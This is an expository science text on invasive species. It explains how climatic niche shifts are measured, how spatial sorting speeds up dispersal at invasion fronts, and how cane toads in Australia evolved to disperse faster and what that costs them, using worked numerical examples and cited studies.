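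Suppose a plant can live wherever the average temperature is between 5 and 25 °C, but a competitor excludes it from places warmer than 18 °C in its native range. If people take it to a continent without that competitor, it can spread into places as warm as 25 °C. Its realized niche has grown by 7 °C, but its fundamental niche has not changed. The plant would have to evolve only to spread into places warmer than 25 °C.

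Field records show only a species' realized niche. Guisan, Petitpierre and colleagues (2014), in *Unifying niche shift studies*, therefore define a niche shift as any change in the realized niche. They stress that these records cannot show whether a shift came from evolved tolerance or another cause.

### Expansion, stability and unfilling

To measure a shift, researchers look up the climate at each place where people have recorded the species. They then plot the records in climate space, a chart whose axes are climate variables instead of longitude and latitude. Quito and Guayaquil, for example, are close together on a map but far apart in climate space, where Guayaquil lies near Rio de Janeiro.

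The records need to be corrected for how common each climate is. Suppose a species occupies one in ten sites in both wet and dry climates. A native region with 900 wet sites and 100 dry ones gives 90 wet records and 10 dry ones, while a new region with 100 wet sites and 900 dry ones gives 10 wet records and 90 dry ones. The species seems to have shifted toward dry climates, but dividing the records by the number of available sites gives 10% for each climate in both regions, so its use of each climate hasn't changed.

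Many studies also compare only analog climates, which exist in both regions. If a species occupies a climate that its native region lacks, the native records cannot show whether it could always have lived there. Within the shared climates, researchers calculate three quantities:

- **Expansion** is the share of the introduced niche in climates that the species does not occupy in its native range.
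- **Stability** is the rest of the introduced niche, in climates that the species occupies in both ranges.
- **Unfilling** is the share of the native niche in climates that the species does not occupy in its introduced range.

The table gives invented counts for a plant in two regions. Each climate is equally common wherever it occurs, so the counts need no correction.

| Climate and average temperature | Native records | Introduced records |
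|---|---|---|
| Cool and wet, 8 °C | 40 | 0 |
| Mild and wet, 14 °C | 100 | 50 |
| Mild and dry, 14 °C | 60 | 30 |
| Warm and dry, 20 °C | 0 | 10 |
| Hot and dry, 26 °C | climate absent | 10 |

The four shared climates contain 90 introduced records, 10 of them in a climate that the plant does not occupy at home. Expansion is therefore 10/90, or 11%, and stability is 89%. Unfilling is 40/200, or 20%. Including the hot climate raises expansion to 20/100, or 20%. Excluding rare climates lowers expansion to zero if warm, dry places are rare in the native region. With a threshold of 10%, the plant has shifted its niche under the first two procedures but not the third.

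Some studies measure only how much the average climate differs between the two ranges. The average temperature at the plant's sites rises from 12.8 °C in the native range to 15.8 °C in the introduced range. It would have risen to 14 °C even if the plant had never entered the two warmer climates, because the plant has not reached the cool one.

### Rare in one study, common in another

Spotted knapweed, a European relative of the thistles, is a much-discussed case. It occupies drier places in North America than in Europe, according to *Desiccation Risk Drives the Spatial Ecology of an Invasive Anuran (Rhinella marina)*. Guisan and colleagues note that it has spread into both warmer and colder climates, so the average temperature at its sites has stayed about the same. A study that measured only that average would miss the shift.

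*Climatic niche shifts are rare among terrestrial plant invaders* (Petitpierre, Kueffer and colleagues, 2012) compared the native and introduced niches of 50 plants that had moved between Eurasia and North America, using only analog climates, to test whether knapweed was typical. Only seven species (14%) had more than 10% expansion, and knapweed was the only one above 50%. Unfilling was much more common, with 24 species (48%) above 10%. Petitpierre and colleagues suggest hybridization and greater competitive strength as possible causes of knapweed's expansion, but many of the other species had also mixed genetically or left enemies and competitors behind without major expansion.

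Five years later, *Climatic niche shifts are common in introduced plants* (Atwater, Ervine and Barney, 2017) reported the opposite, finding shifts in 65–100% of 815 species on five continents, depending on the measure. The university's announcement (Virginia Tech, 2017) reported shifts in all 815 species, the top of that range. The shifts were largest in long-lived and cultivated plants, and they generally followed the climates available on each continent. Species native to more than one continent also occupied different climates on each, though the differences were smaller, so some of the apparent shift arises without any introduction.

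The two papers' titles contradict each other, but the studies counted different things. Petitpierre and colleagues counted a shift only when a species had expanded substantially into climates that were available in its native range. A plant living in a warmer mix of the same climates would not count as shifted by that definition, but could under a measure of overall difference.

*Niche Dynamics of Alien Plant Species in Mediterranean Europe* shows how much the number of niche shifts depends on the definition. Of the 80 most widespread alien plants there, 57 (71%) occupied significantly different climates from those in their native range, but only 15 (19%) had both a significant difference and at least 10% expansion. The second figure is close to the 14% in the 2012 study. Among the 57, unfilling averaged 42% and expansion 11%.

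The choice of index can also change the conclusion for a single group. Schoener's D, a common measure of niche overlap, runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical niches). *Niche Conservatism Shapes Invasion Patterns of Opuntia Species*, a study of prickly pears, reports values of only 0.28–0.50, which suggest a large change, but it also reports stability above 89% and expansion of 1.9–10.4%. The cacti occupied nearly the same climates in both ranges, but in different proportions.

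It is harder to settle how to treat climates found in only one range. Guisan and colleagues found that studies restricted to analog climates, those found in both ranges, mostly reported little change. They recommend repeating each analysis with different cut-offs for rare climates, from the most common 75% up to all of them. All five had also worked on the 2012 study, so they were partly defending their own method. Their reason for the restriction is sound, but the restriction excludes the places where an invader has moved furthest from its native conditions. A low expansion figure for analog climates therefore cannot show that the species would have survived everywhere it now lives.

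Published case studies probably exaggerate how often niche shifts occur. Guisan and colleagues counted shifts in about half of roughly 180 species across 36 studies. Most of the studies that reported shifts covered only one or a few species, and journals may have been more willing to publish a shift than the absence of one.

### What the newer comparisons add

In *Climatic niche conservatism in non-native plants depends on introduction history and biogeographic context*, Rönnfeldt, Holle and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,566 introductions of 316 plant species to eight regions, using analog climates. Median stability was 78.4%, median unfilling 17.6% and median expansion 0.78%. Every region had exceptions, with expansion above 50% in a few cases. All 316 species had reached the Pacific Islands, so they may spread more readily than most introduced plants.

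Native and introduced niches were more similar than expected by chance in 45.5% of the introductions, close to the 46% of species in the 2012 study. The remaining introductions do not show that niches shifted, because failing to detect similarity does not demonstrate a difference. By this test, only 20 species retained their niche in every region, and 47 did so in none. A result from one continent therefore does not reliably predict what the same species will do on another.

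Unfilling was lower where plants had been present longer, which suggests that many are still spreading into suitable climates. Petitpierre and colleagues had found no significant effect of time since introduction, but they studied far fewer species.

Niche shifts also vary among animals. *Niche conservatism of Aedes albopictus and Aedes aegypti* cites work finding that non-native birds in Europe, and most of 29 vertebrate species, kept their native niches. In *Smaller climatic niche shifts in invasive than non-invasive alien ant species*, Bates, Ollier and Bertelsmeier (2020) compared 82 introduced ant species. The invasive ones had shifted less than the others, so ants do not seem to become invasive through an unusual ability to enter new climates.

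Niche expansion was greatest among ants with small native niches and ranges, and Rönnfeldt and colleagues also found more of it in plants with small native ranges. Competitors or barriers may have confined such species at home to a fraction of the climates they tolerate. Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because more climates count as new for a species that occupies few at home.

Comparing sexual and asexual plants roughly tests whether evolution drives niche expansion. Sexual species reshuffle their genes every generation, so they should usually adapt faster. *Niche dynamics of alien species do not differ among sexual and apomictic flowering plants* compared 13 pairs of related species, each with one sexual member and one that sets seed without fertilisation. Fourteen of the 26 species had expanded significantly, but the way they reproduced made no difference. A study of 13 pairs could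 easily miss a modest effect, but the result counts against evolution as the main cause.

### Cane toads in dry and cold Australia

The cane toad's climatic niche has shifted markedly in Australia. The toad now occupies more than 1.2 million square kilometres of the country, according to *new insights into how invasive species occupy large regions*, a summary from Portugal's science foundation, FCT. Its range extends from Queensland rainforests with more than 1,000 mm of rain a year to western areas where fresh water is scarce for much of the year. It has also moved uphill. *Cane toads adapt rapidly to cool temperatures and are invading high elevation* (2014), a summary of work by McCann and colleagues, reports toads at up to 1,100 m in New South Wales, where summer daytime ground temperatures were about 18 °C at high sites and 25 °C at lower ones.

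*Realized niche shift during a global biological invasion* (Tingley, Vallinoto and colleagues, 2014) used two kinds of model to separate the toads' fundamental niche from their realized niche. One estimated the fundamental niche by predicting from the toads' physiology where they could live. The other described the realized niche using the places where people had found toads.

The cane toad's realized niche appears to have shifted in Australia, without evolved changes in the traits that limit its range. In South America, the toads are absent from dry climates like those they occupy in Australia. A closely related species lives in those areas and probably keeps them out. Australia has no such relative, and the toads there largely fill their fundamental niche behind the invasion front.

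The toads may also have encountered dry conditions in their native range that climate maps do not show. Cheung and colleagues describe native toads on sandy beaches in French Guiana, where water drains quickly and fresh water is patchy, although rainfall maps class these beaches as wet. Guisan and colleagues warn that conditions scattered across the native range but widespread in the invaded range can make a niche appear to shift.

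In the Philippines, the toad's niche has changed less. *Niche shifts and environmental non-equilibrium undermine the usefulness of ecological niche models* found that the toads live in hotter and wetter climates there than in their native range, but that the two niches still mostly matched in statistical tests.

### When a shift is evidence of evolution

To attribute a shift to evolution, researchers need to show that the new climate existed in the native range and that the species could have reached it. They also need to rule out the loss of competitors or enemies as the cause. The most direct evidence is a common-garden experiment in which introduced populations tolerate conditions that no native population can, even one from the most extreme part of the native range.

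Few studies have combined maps with experiments in this way. Guisan and colleagues cite one on the mite *Halotydeus destructor*, in which a predicted niche shift corresponded with greater thermal resistance in the invading mites.

Australian cane toads have evolved to perform better in heat. *The thermal dependency of locomotor performance evolves rapidly within an invasive species* describes how researchers bred toads from different climates and raised the offspring in the same conditions. The offspring of toads from the hotter north-west outperformed those of toads from the cooler north-east at high temperatures, but not at low ones. Plasticity cannot explain this difference, though maternal effects could have contributed.

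This result is compatible with that of Tingley and colleagues, because toads that move better in the heat may spread through hot country faster even if their ancestors could already have survived there. The breeding experiment shows that the toads' performance in heat evolved within Australia, but not that they needed this change to occupy the north-west.

A species can also evolve quickly without a niche shift. Purple loosestrife evolved earlier flowering in Canada, but the species already lived with short summers in Sweden, part of its native range.

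### What shifts do to risk maps

Governments use maps of suitable climate to decide which species to keep out and where to look for those that have arrived. Researchers usually make these maps by fitting a statistical model to records of a species in its native range and applying it to another continent. The method assumes the species will occupy the same climates in both places.

Expansion makes such a map understate the risk of invasion. A map based on the native records of the invented plant would mark warm, dry places as safe, although 10 of its 100 introduced records are there. Another 10 are in a hot, dry climate unlike any in the native region, so predictions for that climate would be extrapolations. Unfilling has the opposite effect, and the map would show cool, wet areas as suitable although the plant is absent. Removing those areas would be a mistake if the plant has just not reached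 them yet.

Petitpierre and colleagues found that models built from native records predicted poorly for 10 of their 50 species, and concluded that the method remains reasonable where the native and introduced regions have similar climates. Atwater and Barney (2021), in *Climatic niche shifts in 815 introduced plant species affect their predicted distributions*, doubt that a niche can be transferred between ranges at all. Kester (2025), in a thesis on introduced plants in North America, also found that ignoring niche shifts made predictions less accurate.

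Records of where a species occurs can be misleading. *Adaptive plasticity and niche expansion in an invasive thistle* warns that collectors search some places far more thoroughly than others, and that their effort may differ between the native and introduced ranges. If few people look for a plant in the dry parts of its native range, finding it in dry parts of another continent will look like niche expansion.

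Guisan and colleagues recommend fitting models to records from both the native and introduced ranges, and separately mapping predictions for climates not found in the native range. This helps once an invader has been spreading for some time, but a species that has just arrived has few records from its introduced range. A map based on its native records is best treated as a minimum estimate of the area at risk, especially if its native range is small.

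## Spatial sorting: why dispersal evolves at an expanding front

A risk map shows where an invader could live, but not how soon it will get there. That depends on how quickly the invader breeds and how far it disperses, meaning how far individuals or their seeds move before breeding. Both traits can evolve while a population spreads. Biologists call the advancing edge of an introduced range the invasion front and the long-occupied part the range core. Individuals at the front often disperse further than those in the core, as cane toads do in Australia.

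Spatial sorting can produce this difference even if good dispersers are no better at surviving or breeding. It works as follows:

1. Individuals differ in how far they disperse, and they inherit part of the difference.
2. The ones that disperse furthest reach empty land first, and the rest fall behind.
3. The fast dispersers breed with one another, because no slow ones are nearby.
4. Their offspring inherit genes for dispersal from both parents and disperse further, on average, than the previous generation did.
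5. The front moves on, and only the fastest of these offspring reach the new edge.

Shine, Brown and Phillips named this process in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time* (2011), though they trace the idea to a 1987 study of lodgepole pine. They point out that animals can reach the front for different reasons, such as speed, endurance or a tendency to travel in a straight line. Some of their offspring inherit several of these traits and outpace both parents, without any new mutations.

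### One round of sorting

Suppose the distances that animals in a population disperse each year follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 km and a standard deviation of 4 km. Only the fastest 5% reach the front, and they average about 18.3 km, which is 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. S in the breeder's equation is therefore 8.3 km. With a heritability of 0.3, R is 2.5 km, and the offspring born at the front disperse about 12.5 km a year.

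The gain depends on what share of the population reaches the front. If the fastest 20% reach it, their offspring average only 11.7 km. A second round with the fastest 5% would raise the average from 12.5 to 15 km if the standard deviation and heritability stayed the same. Both would probably fall, because parents selected this strictly are more alike than the population they came from.

The 95% of animals that fell behind average 9.6 km, and their offspring average 9.9 km. If all the animals breed equally well, the next generation as a whole still averages 10 km. Sorting has concentrated the genes for dispersal at the front without making them more common overall.

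### A model in which dispersal brings no advantage

Individuals at a front usually have few competitors, so they may leave more offspring than individuals in the core. In earlier models, dispersal could therefore have increased through ordinary natural selection. Shine and colleagues excluded this possibility by using a computer model in which genes did not affect how many offspring an individual left.

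In the model, a sample of 1,000 individuals showed no net selection on dispersal after 500 generations in a space that the population already filled. After 100 generations of expansion, highly dispersive genes were common in a sample of 1,000 individuals from the front. Sorting can therefore raise dispersal on its own. The model does not show how much sorting contributes to real invasions, and Shine and colleagues acknowledged that its effect might be trivial compared with that of natural selection.

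They proposed a field test. If fast dispersers at a real front leave no more offspring than slow ones, or fewer, natural selection cannot explain why dispersal is rising there. In 2011 they did not have enough data to apply it, even for cane toads.

### Low density and rapid breeding

In most invasions, sorting works together with the advantage of low density. Fast dispersers arrive where food is plentiful and rivals are few, leave more offspring, and so spread their genes for dispersal. Phillips, Brown and colleagues (2008), in *Reid's paradox revisited*, called this combination spatial selection, but *Pushed to the edge* applies the term only to the low-density advantage.

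Low density also favours rapid reproduction. In a crowded core, extra young mostly starve, but on empty land a lineage that matures early and breeds often multiplies quickly. This is ordinary natural selection, and it could happen even if every individual dispersed equally far.

Perkins, Phillips and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of dispersal and life history interact to drive accelerating spread*, modeled the cane toad's spread across northern Australia to separate these effects. They varied which traits could evolve and compared how far the simulated toads spread in 72 years.

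| Traits that could evolve | Distance spread |
|---|---|
| None | 470 km |
| Growth of the young | 601 km |
| Dispersal | 677 km |
| Both | 1,004 km |

Growth alone added 131 km and dispersal alone added 207 km, but together they added 534 km. The interaction therefore accounts for 196 km, or 37% of the gain. When the young grew and survived better, populations at the front multiplied faster, which increased the advantage of arriving early and made dispersal evolve further.

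These shares are rough. Perkins and colleagues chose the heritabilities, between 0.10 and 0.21, so that the model reproduced measured differences between toads near the release site and toads near the front. The model therefore cannot test whether those differences evolved. It also assumes that toads near the release site have barely changed since 1935. The model's results fit that assumption for dispersal, which changed only 4% as much there as at the front, but not for the two growth traits, which changed 76% and 84% as much. This makes the share due to dispersal more reliable than the shares that involve growth.

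### Is sorting a kind of natural selection?

Sorting can occur without the unequal reproduction that defines natural selection. Shine and colleagues considered widening the definition of natural selection to include sorting, but preferred to call it a separate process because a wider definition would hide this difference.

Phillips and Perkins (2019), in *Spatial sorting as the spatial analogue of natural selection*, stressed the similarity instead, although Phillips was also an author of the 2011 paper. In their model, a population advances along a row of empty patches, one patch per generation. Each variant of a gene has a temporal fitness W, the number of surviving offspring per carrier, and a spatial fitness V, the chance that each of them moves to the next patch. If the variant A has frequency p in the front patch and the alternative is a, the frequency of A in the next front patch is

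V<sub>A</sub>W<sub>A</sub>p / (V<sub>A</sub>W<sub>A</sub>p + V<sub>a</sub>W<sub>a</sub>(1 − p))

If both variants leave equally many offspring, W cancels out, leaving the standard equation for natural selection with V in place of W.

When the variants differ in both respects, the one with the larger product VW takes over the front. Suppose carriers of a fast variant leave 2 offspring, of which 80% move on, while carriers of a slow variant leave 2.8, of which 40% move on. The products are 1.6 and 1.12, so a fast variant that starts at 1% of the front population makes up more than half of it after 13 generations, even though its carriers leave 29% fewer offspring.

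The dispute is largely about which offspring to count. The fast variant becomes less common across the whole population, because its carriers leave fewer offspring, but more common at the front. Biologists who define fitness as offspring anywhere will call sorting a separate process, while those who define it as offspring at the front will call it selection. Both sides agree about what happens to the genes. In simulations, Weiss-Lehman and Shaw found that sorting resembles natural selection in some respects (*Contrasting effects of ecological and evolutionary processes on range expansions and shifts*). For example, dispersal evolves more when more genes affect it.

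Lowe (2015) suggests that sorting may also help explain why foreign genes sometimes spread through a species even though hybrids survive or breed poorly. If hybrids disperse further than their neighbours, they can keep founding new populations despite their lower fitness.

### Trade-offs between dispersal, reproduction and competition

Dispersal diverts resources from other uses, as defence does in plants. An animal that puts more energy into long legs or flight muscle has less for producing eggs or fighting its neighbours. In the model of Phillips and Perkins, a variant that raises reproduction by 25% but lowers the chance of moving on by 20% neither gains nor loses at the front, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Reproduction can therefore rise or fall during an invasion, depending on how strongly it trades off against dispersal.

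The ability to compete with one's own species matters less at the front than in the crowded core. *Living on the Edge* (Haubrock, Abreo and colleagues, October 2026), a review of invasion fronts, reports that highly dispersive fish and crayfish can be poorer competitors or less fertile once their populations become dense.

Competition with other species may still matter at the front. According to the same review, garlic mustard plants there make more of the chemicals that suppress native plants, while plants in the core have evolved to make less. A front population can therefore compete well with native plants even if it competes poorly with its own species.

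### How fast a front moves

The standard formula for the speed of a front, which goes back to the geneticist R. A. Fisher in 1937, is

v = 2√(rD)

Here r is the growth rate of a sparse population, and D is its dispersal rate, in square kilometres per year. If r is 1 per year and D is 25 km² per year, the front advances 10 km per year.

The formula follows from what happens at the thin leading edge, where individuals are too sparse to compete. Suppose density there falls off exponentially with distance, at a rate a per kilometre. Growth then pushes the edge forward by r/a km a year, and dispersal pushes it by Da, so

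v = r/a + Da

The smallest value this sum can take is 2√(rD), when a is √(r/D). A population released in one place settles to that speed.

Doubling D raises the speed by only 41%, because speed depends on the square root of D. But D grows with the square of the distance that individuals move, so animals that travel twice as far each year double the speed of the front. Phillips and Perkins note that r and D roughly correspond to W and V in their model, so evolution at the front should favour whatever makes the invasion faster.

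If the growth rate r and the dispersal rate D stay constant, the front advances at a constant speed. *Invasion fronts with variable motility* (2012) analyses a model in which individuals differ in their dispersal rate and mutation changes it at random. In this model, dispersal at the front keeps rising. If D rises in proportion to time, t, the speed rises with √t and the distance covered with t<sup>3/2</sup>.

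*Non-local competition slows down front acceleration during dispersal evolution* (2018) found that competition between all the individuals in one place slows the front, but the distance it travels still grows as t<sup>3/2</sup>. Acceleration is weaker in sexual populations, where the distance grows as t<sup>5/4</sup> (*Front propagation of a sexual population with evolution of dispersion*, 2021). This is probably because an exceptional disperser usually mates with a less exceptional one, and their offspring fall between the two.

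| Model | Distance grows with | Distance after four times as long | Speed after four times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersal does not evolve | t | 4 times as far | unchanged |
| Dispersal evolves, asexual | t<sup>3/2</sup> | 8 times as far | doubled |
| Dispersal evolves, sexual | t<sup>5/4</sup> | 5.7 times as far | 1.4 times as fast |

The results for evolving dispersal assume that it can increase without limit. Real bodies have limits, so a real front must eventually stop accelerating.

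Ecological processes can also make a front accelerate, so acceleration alone does not prove sorting. Perkins and colleagues list rare long-distance movements, dispersal that depends on crowding, conditions that vary over time, and Allee effects, in which individuals do worse at low density, for example because they cannot find mates.

### What weakens sorting

Patchy habitat makes dispersal riskier, because an individual that leaves a good patch will often land in a worse one. Phillips and Perkins cite early models in which dispersal evolved towards zero for this reason, unless conditions also changed over time. Gaps in the habitat can also halt a front, which lets slower individuals catch up and breed with the fast ones. If 100 newcomers with a fast variant at 60% frequency join 100 residents with it at 20%, its frequency in the combined group is 40%.

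Accidental jumps bring individuals to the front that did not get there through their own ability. If half of the parents at the front in the earlier example had come by truck and were a random sample of the population, the parents would average 14.1 km instead of 18.3 km, and their offspring 11.2 km instead of 12.5 km. Jumps are not always random, though. Shine and colleagues suggest that sorting could favour traits that help a species travel as a stowaway, such as a tendency to cling to vehicles or other animals.

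If females mate before they disperse, the fathers are unsorted and the gain is halved, as it is with the truck. Shaw and Kokko (2015) also stress the timing of mating relative to dispersal in their study of how dispersal evolves in spreading populations.

Dispersing can also kill an organism or leave it less energy for breeding. Under the VW rule, a variant that doubles the chance of reaching the next patch will spread at the front unless it halves the number of surviving offspring. Dispersal can therefore evolve there despite large fitness losses, consistent with simulations by Phillips and colleagues in which it rose at the front across a wide range of fitness losses and growth rates.

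Allee effects are a more serious obstacle. Sorting still sends the best dispersers to the edge, but they are too sparse there to do well. *Pushed to the edge* used two models to show that this can turn the usual positive feedback into a negative one that slows the invasion.

Once the front has passed, dispersal loses the advantage it had there. In the earlier two-variant example, carriers of the slow variant leave 1.4 times as many offspring as carriers of the fast one. If only reproduction matters behind the front, a slow variant that has fallen to 1% of the population there will recover to more than half in 14 generations.

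Sorting can also reduce dispersal in the places that good dispersers leave. Shine and colleagues suggest that island insects could lose their wings this way, because the strongest fliers leave and the weakest breed with one another. *Dispersal evolution in currents* (2021) found a similar pattern in water, where sorting and natural selection together left upstream populations much more inclined to stay where they were born.

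### Field evidence beyond the cane toad

Shine and colleagues cite several species in which individuals at an expanding front have bodies better suited to dispersal. Crickets there are more likely to have large wings, butterflies have stronger flight muscles, and lodgepole pine seeds have larger wings relative to their weight. Among introduced species, harlequin ladybirds nearer the front fly faster, a pattern found along two separate routes. In South Africa, the wing and head shape of the introduced common myna varies with distance from the range core, especially among females.

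Behaviour is less consistent. Haubrock and colleagues cite studies in which round gobies and signal crayfish at the front were no more aggressive than those in the core, or were less aggressive, although biologists often expect animals at the front to be bolder and more aggressive.

Most of these comparisons show a difference between front and core but not its cause. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of sorting by letting some populations spread normally and shuffling the positions of individuals in others. In *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, for example, beetle populations that spread normally went 8.9% further in ten generations than shuffled ones.

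A study from the sub-Antarctic Kerguelen Islands shows how hard it is to get equally good evidence outdoors. The flightless, predatory ground beetle *Merizodus soledadinus* arrived at Port-Couvreux in 1913 and reached Port-Elisabeth in the 1970s, Isthme-Bas in 2010–2011 and Val Studer in 2012. Renault, Rantier and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of dispersal capacities during range expansion*, collected adults from all four sites and released them one at a time on the same sandy beach. They followed each beetle for up to 35 minutes, tracing its path in the sand with a nail, and obtained 12 complete paths per site.

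Beetles from the two newest sites walked further than those from Port-Couvreux and changed direction less. Port-Elisabeth beetles fell in between on most measures. Among 152 measured beetles, those from the newer sites were generally larger, and those from Val Studer had longer legs than those from Port-Couvreux. An enzyme involved in energy supply was also more active in beetles from the newer sites.

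Sorting would produce this pattern, but the study cannot show that the differences are genetic, because Renault and colleagues tested adults that had grown up in the wild. The larvae survive poorly in captivity. Beetles at the front have more prey, so they may grow larger and stronger for that reason. The researchers reply that the size difference persists for years after the beetles arrive, when prey has declined. This makes food a less likely explanation for size, but it does not rule out other effects of growing up at different sites.

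Drift is also a possible cause, because all four sites belong to one invasion and earlier work found the least genetic diversity in the newest populations. Studying a second, independent line of spread would be a better test. Harlequin ladybirds, for example, became faster along two such routes.

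## Cane toads in Australia: faster dispersal and its costs

Cane toads spread through Australia along two routes but became faster along only one. People took 150 toads from Puerto Rico to Hawai'i in 1932 because sugar growers wanted them to eat insects that damaged their cane. In 1935, people took toads from Hawai'i to Queensland and released the offspring along much of the coast. The toads failed to control the insects but kept spreading, and they entered Western Australia in 2009, according to Particle's *Can drying them out stop the cane toads invasion of WA*.

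The toads spread north-west through the tropics and south along the coast into New South Wales, but dry country blocked the way to the south-west. Shine, Alford and colleagues (2021) report in *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* that the north-western front advanced by less than 15 km a year at first and later by more than 50 km a year. The southern front has moved by less than 10 km a year.

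### How far a toad moves in a night

Shine and colleagues pooled 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 adult toads in French Guiana, Hawai'i and Australia. Cane toads mostly hide by day and move at night, so the researchers located each toad's daytime shelter, usually every day for at least five days, and measured the straight-line distance between successive shelters. A return to the same shelter counted as zero.

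Cane toads moved little in their native range, Hawai'i and eastern Australia. Across tropical Australia, the average distance they moved rose from about 20 m a day in the range core to 200 m at the invasion front.

That average depends on how often a toad changes shelter and how far it moves each time. For example, a toad that moves 50 m to a new shelter on 40% of nights averages 20 m a day. If it stops returning to old shelters and moves 50 m every night, the average rises to 50 m. To average 200 m, it must also move four times as far each night.

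Shine and colleagues conclude that the toads lost their attachment to particular shelters before they began travelling further each night. In eastern Australia, toads nearer the front changed shelter more often but did not travel further. In the tropical north-west, most toads changed shelter almost every night, and distances were longest near the front. In the wet season, a toad suffers little harm by not returning to its shelter, and once toads stop returning, differences in stamina and speed start to determine which of them reach the front.

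The evidence for this order is only suggestive because it comes mostly from comparing places. Some populations outside the north-west also changed shelter on most nights. In the north-west, toads at the very front changed shelter slightly less often than those behind them, perhaps because moist shelters are hard to find in dry country.

Toads at a fast front need to move in a consistent direction as well as a long way. A toad that moved 20 m every night in a straight line would cover 7.3 km in a year, less than the early front advanced. The early front must therefore have depended on unusually mobile toads or on people, and Particle reports that the sugar industry distributed toads along the east coast in 1937. At 200 m a night, a toad would cover 50 km in 250 nights of straight travel, but if it chose a random direction each night, it would typically end up only about 3 km from where it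 started (200 m × √250).

### Why the native range settles the direction of change

The difference between the front and the core could have arisen because toads at the front became more mobile, or because toads in the core became less mobile after the front passed. Australian data alone cannot show which happened, because nobody tracked the first toads in 1935.

Data from the native range can show which Australian toads changed. The 33 toads that researchers tracked at four sites in French Guiana in 2017 were about as sedentary as those in long-settled parts of Australia. If they had moved 200 m a day, the Queensland toads would be the ones that had changed. An earlier study in Amazonian Brazil, which used different methods, found net movements of about 30 m a day. The other published information on native toads before the French Guiana study came from Central America, where the toads belong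 to what biologists now consider a separate species.

Cane toads in their native range can also travel far. At Montjoly Beach in French Guiana, toads that changed shelter went as far per move as toads near the Australian front. Shine and colleagues suggest that all cane toads are capable of long journeys but usually make them only in particular conditions, while those at the tropical front travel whenever the weather allows. The ability probably came from the native range, and toads in Australia became readier to use it.

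### Do the offspring inherit it?

Phillips, Brown and Shine (2010), in *Evolutionarily accelerated invasions*, bred toads from populations that had been in Australia for different lengths of time. The offspring of toads from the invasion front dispersed faster than the offspring of toads from the long-established core, as their parents had in the field, so environment alone does not explain the difference.

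Toads also inherit a tendency to travel straight. According to *The straight and narrow path*, offspring of toads from the invasion front followed straighter paths than offspring of toads from long-established populations, and individual offspring resembled their parents in how straight their paths were. At a single site, paths became steadily less straight over the ten years after the front passed.

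In a common-garden experiment, *The evolution of growth rates on an expanding range edge* (2009) found that tadpoles and juveniles from the front also grew about 30% faster than those from older populations. Faster growth lets toads breed at a younger age. But growth is the trait most open to maternal effects, which are strongest early in life. Dispersal and path direction are safer evidence of genetic change because researchers measure them in older animals.

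The toads' skeletons have changed as well. Hudson, McCurry and colleagues (2016), in *Constructing an Invasion Machine*, compared toads from the core and the front in three dimensions and found differences of 0.5% to 16.5% in average bone dimensions. Front toads have wider forelimbs, narrower hindlimbs and more compact skulls. The paper suggests that this build is better suited to bounding (a series of short, quick hops) than to single long leaps. In *The Accelerating Anuran*, researchers filmed toads on a raceway and found regional differences in how they hop, including among toads raised in captivity.

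Measurements of more than 3,000 wild toads show that limbs are long relative to body size in populations settled for many decades, shortest in places colonised 11–20 years before, and long again at the invasion front. One explanation is that natural selection first favoured short limbs, which suit bounding, and spatial sorting then overrode it at the front. Toads with longer hindlimbs do cover more ground each day.

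Estimates from 489 captive-bred offspring put the heritability of limb measurements between 2% and 17%, depending on the bone, and at 10% for the whole leg. The estimates for the thigh and upper-arm bones are too low to distinguish from zero. With a heritability of 10%, parents whose legs are one standard deviation longer than average have offspring whose legs are only a tenth of a standard deviation longer than average. The change per generation is small, but *Comparisons through time and space suggest rapid evolution of dispersal behaviour* (Alford, Brown and colleagues, 2009) counts about 50 generations in the toads' first 70 years in Australia. If parents at the invasion front had legs half a standard deviation longer than their generation's average every time, legs would lengthen by 2.5 standard deviations over those 50 generations. The dip in the middle of the invasion shows that selection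 was less steady than this.

Some differences between regions are not inherited. Shine (2019) found that sprint distance differed between toad populations, which points to inheritance, but that relative heart size depended only on experimental conditions. Body length depended on both population and experimental conditions.

### What dispersal costs

Constant travel seems to damage the toads' spines. Toads at the invasion front have a high rate of spinal arthritis, particularly those with long legs. Researchers have also found a bacterium, *Ochrobactrum anthropi*, in toads with diseased spines, so infection may contribute along with wear.

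It is harder to measure whether toads at the invasion front die younger, because a marked toad that disappears may have died or moved away. Researchers who spent years marking and recapturing toads near Darwin found none that stayed longer than a year.

Kelehear and Shine (2020), in *Tradeoffs between dispersal and reproduction at an invasion front of cane toads*, dissected more than 1,200 toads from the same area over three years, starting in 2008, three years after the first toads arrived. Average testes mass rose from 0.20 g in the first year to 0.25 g in the second and 0.29 g in the third. The toads also became heavier, and relative to body mass the testes were larger in the second year but smaller again in the third. Ovaries did not change significantly, but this is weak evidence because an ovary is also small just after a female has spawned.

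Kelehear and Shine interpret their results as a trade-off between dispersal and reproduction, though their evidence from individual toads is weak. Toads with longer legs had smaller testes and ovaries, but leg length accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in testis size and 1.6% of the variation in ovary size. Toads at the invasion front also have narrower heads, so a trade-off predicts smaller ovaries in narrow-headed females, yet these females had larger ones. Better evidence for the trade-off is an earlier finding they cite, that females from the front bred less often than females from the range core, even in standardised conditions.

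The changes near Darwin were too fast to be explained by selection on the toads living there. Female leg length, relative to body size, fell by about half a standard deviation between the first and second years, or roughly one generation, since toads there mature in about a year. With a heritability of 11%, the estimate for the shin bone, the parents would have needed legs about 4.5 standard deviations shorter than average, which is impossible in practice. Either conditions changed how the toads grew or different toads arrived each year. The second is likely, since no marked toads stayed for more than a year. Sorting would also produce this pattern, with long-legged toads passing through first and shorter-legged ones following.

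Travelling toads might also save energy by using less of it on their immune systems. Brown, Shine and Rollins (2025), in *Does a biological invasion modify host immune responses to parasite infection?*, tested this on the captive-bred offspring of toads from ten sites across northern Australia. They exposed 228 young toads to larvae of a lungworm that came to Australia with the first toads, and kept 80 unexposed. About four months later, 101 of the exposed toads had worms in their lungs.

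Compared with toads of Queensland ancestry, those of Western Australian ancestry, from at or near the front, had:

- fewer eosinophils, white blood cells that help fight parasites
- blood that was less able to engulf foreign particles
- no significant difference in spleen size or in the numbers of three other kinds of white blood cell
- a stronger response to heavy infection in two measures, because their neutrophils (another kind of white blood cell) and the ability of their blood plasma to kill bacteria increased with the number of worms

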